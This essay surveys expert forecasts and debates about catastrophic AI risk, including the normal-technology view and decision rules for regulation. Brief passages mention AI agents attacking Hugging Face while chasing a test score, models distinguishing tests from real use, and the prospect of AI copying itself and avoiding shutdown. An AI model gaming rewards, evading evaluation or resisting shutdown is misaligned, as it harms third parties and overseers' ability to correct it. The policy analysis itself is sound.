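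Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the objection that preoccupation with apocalyptic scenarios distracts from existing harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, partly funded the survey. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that worried people were more likely to respond and found no large effect.

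### Death, wealth and happiness

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

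| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A 10% chance of such a disaster is appalling but far from a near-certainty, and a catastrophe that just met the threshold would leave nine in ten people alive. If progress is rapid, the panel's median expert also gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

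Other alarming figures concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who considered 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if current trends continue, 18 of these risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would be enough to count as a catastrophe. That is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, or about $12 per person worldwide.

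According to MIT Sloan, the survey's second scenario assumes that governments and companies take reasonable, cost-effective measures. In that scenario, only five risks stay above 10%. They include mass unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power, which are two of the main ways AI could harm most people without killing them.

The best source on ordinary people's living standards is the panel's next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress.

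The same experts expect rich economies to grow by 5% in 2050 under rapid progress, up from about 2% a year recently, and developing economies by nearly 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. People in poor countries would gain, but their economies would grow only about 1 percentage point faster than rich ones, down from about 2.4. Since their populations are also growing faster, their income per person might hardly catch up. This fits Trammell and Patel's argument that automation removes the advantage of plentiful underused labour.

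Forecasters expect AI to have little effect on average life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever happens to AI. This is evidence against the view that experts expect most people to end up worse off. But median forecasts are a poor guide to extreme outcomes, because a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of life as usual will still give a median close to today's figure. Surveys also cover only survivors, so the average would leave out anyone killed in a catastrophe.

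### The people who build it

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade (L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)).

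These are high figures for such a short period. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% risk over ten years would become about 54% by 2100. But Hubinger and Hinton may well expect the danger to pass once people have solved the alignment problem or failed to. Even so, a 10% risk by 2036 is more pessimistic than the FRI panel's 10% by 2100.

Older estimates are similar, but they are for vaguer outcomes that could fall short of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, giving a 20% probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

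Laboratory staff know the most about unreleased models, but they are an unrepresentative sample. People who think AI might kill everyone have more reason to take a job in alignment than people who find the idea silly. Staff whose wealth depends on their company's value also benefit if investors believe that its product will be enormously powerful, though telling the public that the product may be deadly invites regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, complained that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior staff are generally more concerned, according to Common Dreams. If they are right, companies' public statements understate the worry inside them. But nobody has published a survey of laboratory staff with a proper sample and a precise question about extinction, so the evidence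 about their views comes from a few outspoken employees out of thousands.

Anthropic polled its staff and the American public about AI progress in August 2026 and published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ mainly about how much further it will advance.

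The public expects less from AI than experts and superforecasters do, but is more pessimistic about its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down. The institute campaigns for such policies, and people can support a slowdown without thinking disaster is likely.

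### How soon

Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

In spring 2026, the FRI panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, provided that it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. These are predictions of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's introduction to the panel, misreported answers to a similar question. It presented predictions of how many panellists would choose each scenario as the probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute had to correct it.

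The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects advanced AI much sooner. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. On November 10, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory, so doubts about whether that acceleration will continue also apply to the forecast.

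The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. Grace's respondents thought AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI had done both mathematical tasks by 2026. The FRI panel has also been cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026, the panel predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

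A reader could reasonably ignore the panel's dates and use its figures for rapid progress, which put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% rather than 2%. The experts expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did, but that doesn't show that they underestimate the risk of extinction, which also depends on the goals AI systems have and how governments respond.

### Eight weeks of argument

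In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether long discussion would reduce the disagreement, as it should if the two sides were ignorant of each other's arguments. Of the 22 participants, 11 were "concerned" experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism movement, and 11 were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants read, debated online and held video calls, and by the end each group could summarise the other's case well.

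The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap between them by about a fifth.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. To show how little even a good question might matter, the report describes a sceptic who starts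 at 1% and would move to about 3.4% after bad news or 0.4% after good news.

Both groups expected AI to exceed humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond that level, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

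These differences came from where each group started. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Both starting points are sensible, and eight weeks of discussion can't settle which one better fits AI systems that don't exist yet.

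The two groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or reduce average well-being to below 4 out of 10. These outcomes are nearer to "harm to most people" than extinction alone is. However, the sceptics spread their 30% over the whole period, and the average person alive today will live through only a small fraction of it.

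The study was small, and FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so its medians don't represent experts in general. It also predates the attack on Hugging Face. Sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the attack was such a demonstration, though the agents were seeking a test score, not power. Since 2025, superforecasters on the 2026 panel have raised their expectations of AI's overall impact about twice as much as the experts have, which at least shows they are willing to change their views.

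### The condition that surveys leave out

Almost no surveys have measured how likely harm is *without strict global regulation*. Grace's respondents could make their own assumptions about what governments would do, and FRI varied the speed of progress but not the law. Some forecasters evidently expect governments to act. The median expert on the FRI panel gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in the 2023 debate said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention. A forecaster who gives a low overall estimate may therefore give a higher one for a world without regulation.

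One small survey came closer to asking about AI without strict global regulation. It asked the audience of a public event at Harvard about "unimpeded" AI advances, and their average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. But people who choose to attend such an event are not typical, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) acknowledges, so the word "unimpeded" may explain little of the difference from other surveys.

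Simple arithmetic limits how much an overall estimate can hide. As before, let H be the harm and R strict global regulation. The overall probability of harm must be at least as large as the part that comes from unregulated worlds, so

P(H | not R) ≤ P(H) / P(not R).

Someone who puts the overall chance of extinction at 10%, and the chance of strict regulation at 50%, can put the risk without regulation at 20% at most. To put that risk at 90%, they would have to be about 89% sure that governments will agree on strict limits, which would be remarkably optimistic. This calculation applies only to the harms in the survey question. No comparable survey gives an overall probability that the median person will become poorer or less powerful, so nobody knows how common it is to be nearly certain of those harms.

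Near-certainty about extinction is rare. Grace and colleagues don't report how many respondents gave 90% or more, but answers to the first version of the question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of answers at or above 90% cannot exceed 0.23² / (0.23² + 0.738²), or about 9%, and the real share is probably well below that. MIRI's leaders and Yampolskiy are thus a small minority, though some of their colleagues may agree with them about an unregulated race but expect governments to stop it.

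In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group thought far too little was known to make any estimate.

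## Why do others say the outcome cannot be known, and what follows?

The Nordic experts who thought too little was known for any estimate were making an old point. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which are often confused. A champagne producer faces risk, because he can't tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a new kind of factory has no such record, because nobody has faced quite the same decision before, and Knight called this uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes gave similar examples in 1937, writing that "we simply do not know" the chance of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time.

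Others, such as Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, replied that a probability is only a degree of belief, which people reveal by the bets they accept. On this view, people can always give a probability, even if they have little evidence for it. But Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. If they avoided the unknown urn because they thought red was unlikely, they should prefer that urn when black wins. They evidently treat not knowing the odds as different from odds of one half.

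AI involves deep uncertainty, meaning that researchers disagree about the right model of events as well as the probabilities. They dispute whether self-improvement will accelerate, what goals training produces and how governments will react. Katzenstein's *Re-sizing Worlds* treats risk and uncertainty as complementary, and AI involves both. An insurer may soon be able to estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud, but it has no records of superintelligence on which to base a similar estimate.

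### Numbers without data or theory

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against estimating the chance of extinction. It starts from the political principle that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom. A forecaster whose estimate is used to justify a restriction therefore has to explain how they arrived at it. The explanation could appeal to past cases, to a theory or to the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

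Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. People have compared extinction by AI to the extinctions of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for today's technology, which is not what worries people.

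A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Physicists can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together, these give a usable estimate of the probability of such an impact. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI companies and governments. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that were right, they couldn't infer from it whether people would keep control.

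That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a relatively worried AI expert and a relatively unworried superforecaster gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that such estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

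Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records don't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of ordinary questions, it would take around a hundred million questions for a standard scoring rule to show reliably which is better. Much of this difficulty comes from the design of the test, though. Suppose the cautious forecaster says 1% about 300 unrelated events that each really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. A test of only rare events can therefore catch this kind of exaggeration fairly quickly. But nobody can find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not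 carry over to it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy alongside scenarios and other tools. Numbers let people check who has predicted AI progress accurately. They are also clearer than words, since an official who reads that disaster is "a real possibility" might take this to mean 1% or 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which can soon be checked against events, but they object to basing law on forecasts of extinction.

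A reader of their essay raised a different problem. Policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk. For climate change, they can at least estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because a company that wants to sell a useful product has to make it do what customers want. The division between capability and safety work is therefore partly artificial, and so is any forecast for a world in which only capability improves.

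If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no estimate of the probability of extinction is authoritative, so it is unjustified to claim that extinction is either almost certain or almost impossible.

### The normal-technology view

Policymakers can't avoid taking some view of AI's future. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) points out that disagreement about AI's trajectory shapes, often implicitly, which risks they put first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "normal", meaning that it is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not meant to sound dismissive.

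The argument depends on separating four steps that people lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Different things limit the speed of each step. A better model speeds up only the first, and most benefits and harms come at the end. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After failures like this, hospitals are slow to trust the next tool. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each improvement worked on real roads. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of their working hours.

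On safety, they doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. They think what matters is a system's power, which people can limit from outside by monitoring the system, auditing it and restricting its access. Someone could accept that offices change slowly and still doubt that these controls would contain a very capable system.

By November 2026 the view had changed a little. Kapoor and colleagues, now joined by Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation called STABL to develop it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They still think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, but they want to study bottlenecks and often remove them. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example,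 they would ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing.

### A confident forecast after all

The claim that nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe is in tension with the claim that AI will change the world slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the slow scenario as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, yet some of their predictions are bold. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project published by Asterisk in November 2025, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In the 2024 essay, they wrote that policies restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could know that if the risk was so hard to estimate.

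They have a partial answer. There is a record of how technologies spread, from electric motors to personal computers, so their spread can be forecast in a way that extinction can't. But the record helps only if AI resembles those technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that they have chosen the wrong comparison, because earlier tools assisted human thought and AI can replace it. She attributes slow adoption to institutions and thinks it reveals little about the technology itself, so a change could take decades and still be unlike any before it.

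*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply, objects that the boldest users set the pace much more than the most cautious ones do. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool while its doctors consult a chatbot on their own phones. The two sides disagree about how many doctors do this. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

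The most dangerous scenarios hardly depend on how quickly hospitals adopt AI. The AI Futures Project's scenario requires only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to adopt it quickly, and laboratories are already willing to do so and face few regulations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case about misuse therefore rests on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that most people will lose their jobs within a few years, but it offers almost no protection against an engineered virus.

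### What 2026 has shown

Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capability grows fast. By the same logic, they told readers not to agree with them just because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. In the joint statement, both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on nearly every existing benchmark, so high scores would not be evidence for one side over the other.

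In the joint statement, both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In 2026, AI proved major mathematical results, including the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. One could reply that people chose the problems and that mathematics needs no laboratory, but the forecast already looks too cautious. This reflects badly on both camps, although the AI Futures members only narrowly agreed with the forecast.

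The 2025 essay also made the testable prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because people were already near the limit of what is possible. In the experiments by Hackenburg and his colleagues, AI beat professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Giving to charity isn't exactly acting against one's interests, and the AI's advantage seems to have come from its speed. But AI doesn't have to write at human speed, so the result still counts against the prediction.

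AI self-improvement matters most. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI research was nowhere close to it, and admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By that standard, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic should make them less confident, although it is not full self-improvement and AI still fails at open-ended research. They reply that even a self-improving system would face external obstacles that a better design can't remove, such as the need for real-world experiments.

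Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents all predicted the calm job market, so it doesn't show which side is right. According to the joint statement, both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work by itself at least as well as the best people. They disagree about what happens afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the statement that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within about a decade.

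They also admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. This matters for policy because someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of slow, manageable change and a 20% chance that this whole picture is mistaken has a strong reason to ask what would happen if it is.

### Not knowing is not the same as being safe

People who hear that a probability is unknown tend to replace it with an unjustified number. Some choose zero because nobody has proved the danger, and others choose one half because there are two possibilities. Dividing the probability equally can't be right, because the answer changes with how people label the outcomes. It gives a 50% chance of extinction if the outcomes are "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not", but 67% if they are extinction by misaligned AI, extinction by misuse and survival.

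In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that haven't happened yet, so measurement can't settle it now.

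The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction doesn't hold. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Some facts about nuclear war could also be discovered in principle, such as what a particular leader plans to do. oliviahelens thinks AI is more like nuclear war than the asteroid, because the outcome depends on countless future decisions by developers and attackers. The truth is probably mixed, since researchers can investigate whether a given training method produces dangerous goals, but nobody can measure in advance how rival governments will behave.

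The more important objection is about what to do while the outcome is unknown. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" noticed that most alarming predictions fail and that this one relied on unproven assumptions. The base-raters' rule was sensible, but they were wrong. The AI Futures Project complains that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain it was safe. It also acknowledges, recalling the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, that one successful warning doesn't show that warnings are usually right. Still, the coronavirus case shows that calling a danger speculative doesn't settle what to do about it.

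### Ways of deciding

A government has to choose a policy whether or not it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The table compares three policies using invented numbers, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100.

| Policy | AI would do little harm anyway | AI causes a catastrophe unless limited | The limits cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strict limits | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Strict limits now | 2 | 52 | 102 |
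| Prepare, and limit AI if warned | 0.2 | 76.2 | 0.2 |

Strict limits add a loss of 2 and prevent half of the catastrophes in the middle column, so the average loss there is 2 + 50 = 52. Preparing adds a loss of 0.2 and gives a 50% chance that a clear warning comes in time for the government to impose the limits, so the average loss is 0.2 plus the midpoint between 52 and 100, or 76.2. The last column covers the possibility that limits backfire, for example by preventing AI from stopping a pandemic. No warning comes in that case, so a government that has only prepared never imposes the limits.

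The usual way to decide is by expected value, which means weighting each loss by its probability and choosing the policy with the smallest total. Leave out the last column for now, and let *p* be the probability of the middle one. The expected loss is 100*p* without limits and 2 + 50*p* with them. These are equal when

*p* = 2 / 50 = 4%.

If regulation halves the chance of catastrophe and costs 2% of what the catastrophe would cost, it lowers the expected loss whenever the chance without regulation is above 4%. If that chance is 10%, the expected loss falls from 10% to 7% of the catastrophe's cost, including the cost of regulation. Campaigners who insist that catastrophe is nearly certain are therefore defending a much stronger claim than they need to justify regulation.

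If preparing is also an option, the threshold for strict limits rises to about 7%. Preparing has an expected loss of 0.2 + 76*p*, which makes it the best of the three policies when *p* is between about 0.8% and 7%.

Other rules don't need probabilities. One is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Using only the first two columns, this favours strict limits, whose worst average loss is 52. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss any of the policies would have brought. The regret is 2 for strictly limiting AI that turns out to be harmless, 48 for doing nothing about AI that turns out to be catastrophic, and 24.2 for only preparing for it, so this rule also favours strict limits.

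Both rules ignore probabilities, which makes them attractive when nobody trusts the estimates but also means they would give the same advice if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Their advice also depends on which possibilities someone thinks to list. If the last column is included, the worst loss from strict limits rises to 102, and so does the greatest regret. Preparing then becomes the best choice under both rules, even though nobody has said whether backfiring is likely. Taken literally, the rule of avoiding the worst case would even recommend having no limits at all if limits only halve the danger, because they can fail and leave people with both the catastrophe and the losses from the limits themselves.

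Keeping options open by delaying a decision works if waiting brings useful information and doesn't remove the choice. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the expertise, legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate it well. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, likewise think that some preparation is justified despite substantial uncertainty.

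### How much weight can the threshold bear?

The general rule is that regulation pays if

*p* > cost of regulation / (share of the risk it removes × cost of catastrophe).

If strict limits remove only a tenth of the risk and still do 2% as much harm as a catastrophe, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. If they remove half the risk but do 10% as much harm as a catastrophe, the threshold is also 20%. With half the risk removed, they would have to do 45% as much harm as a catastrophe to raise the threshold to 90%. Near-certainty of catastrophe would be needed to justify strict limits only if they were almost useless or did almost as much harm as they prevented.

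A loss of 2% of the lives of eight billion people is 160 million lives, about as many as the world loses from all causes in two and a half years. If limits delayed a superintelligence that would have ended death from disease and old age by that long, the loss could be roughly as large as the example assumes. Someone who expects much smaller medical gains, or thinks a less capable AI could provide the same ones, would put the loss well below 2% and the threshold well below 4%.

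The typical researcher's estimate of 5% or 10% is above 4%, while the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, 0.38%, is far below it. So it matters which estimates to trust. If people who refuse to give a number accept the assumptions about cost and effectiveness but still oppose limits, they are acting as though the chance were below 4%, and it is fair to ask them why.

Uncertainty about the probability also doesn't make it small. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a forecasting contest, allows for uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude and estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates warns that averages are misleading here, and thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. Even if he is right, the risk that matters for a decision can be higher. Suppose nine of ten equally plausible theories of AI imply a 1% risk and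 the tenth implies 50%. The risk is then most likely 1%, but someone who doesn't know which theory is right faces an overall risk of 5.9%, so one alarming theory that nobody can rule out can be enough to cross the 4% line.

Critics reply, with good reason, that regulation's effects are as uncertain as the danger, and that the assumption that it would halve the risk is as much a guess as any estimate of the probability of extinction. If the limits in the example had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, the threshold would rise from 4% to 6%, and a 5% chance would raise it to 14%. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on the spread of AI would be brittle, because rivals can match the leading systems within months and nothing in AI is as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls and leave society unprepared.

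Another worry is that a large enough possible loss can justify anything. In Pascal's wager, for example, the chance of infinite happiness makes believing in God seem the better bet, even if God's existence is very unlikely. Similarly, if counting everyone who might live in the future makes extinction a million times worse, while the downside of regulation stays the same, the threshold falls from 4% to one in 25 million. Almost any story about extinction could then justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor think even a 1% risk to billions of living people would imply drastic measures, so they insist on better grounds for that estimate.

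This objection defeats arguments from tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk at 10% and counts only people alive today, since societies routinely spend money to prevent much less likely disasters. Winter and Bullock add that the possible benefits might be as vast as the losses, for instance if AI prevented a nuclear war. Yet their own reasoning is similar to what they criticise when they write that even a 5% chance of some good effect would justify spending heavily on preparation. They would reply that preparation wastes only public money, while restrictions might lose the technology's benefits.

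Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is harder to answer with arithmetic. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. This principle is sound for private choices, but a company that builds a system that might kill everybody is imposing its own disputed belief, that the system is safe enough, on people who never agreed to it. A liberal can therefore use the same principle to argue for restrictions or against them.

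### The evidence dilemma

The hardest question is when to act, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, so governments can't be sure how long they have.

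Winter and Bullock give the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of acting too early. Personal computers made this 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost at once. Such rules also tend to outlast their purpose. If a restriction that should have lasted one year lasted ten, and its harm rose from 2% to 20% of that of a catastrophe, the 4% threshold would become 40%. But they also point out that epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed Covid-19 as less common than flu, because people find it hard to take exponential growth seriously until it is far advanced.

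Regulating too strictly is easier to correct than regulating too loosely. A legislature can repeal a bad law, even if it takes far too long, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, let alone reverse an extinction. This is a stronger reason for caution about extinction than about unemployment, because a government could still compensate people who lost their jobs.

How long to wait depends on whether a warning would come in time. In the table, preparing has an even chance of producing a timely warning. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, preparing is better than strict limits only if that chance is above two thirds. There are reasons to doubt that it is so high. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before they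 understood what their agents were doing to Hugging Face. A warning also has to persuade people who disagree about what it means. The philosopher of science Funtowicz calls problems "post-normal" when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent, and gives the pandemic as an example. More research helps with such problems but can't settle them on its own.

The two camps largely agree on preparation, which can raise the chance of a useful warning and doesn't require settling the probability of extinction first. In their joint statement, members of the AI Futures Project and the normal-technology pair support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also think governments should watch for rapid self-improvement taking place in secret.

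They disagree about binding limits. Winter and Bullock oppose an international treaty against developing the most advanced AI, and consider it unrealistic in the near future. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. That is a serious objection to one country limiting AI alone, but a much weaker objection to limits that bind every country able to build it.

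## Why would regulation have to be global, and how close is it?

Campaigners want limits to be global because, like Winter and Bullock, they fear that authoritarian states would continue research that democracies had given up. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are rough, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, whoever built it.

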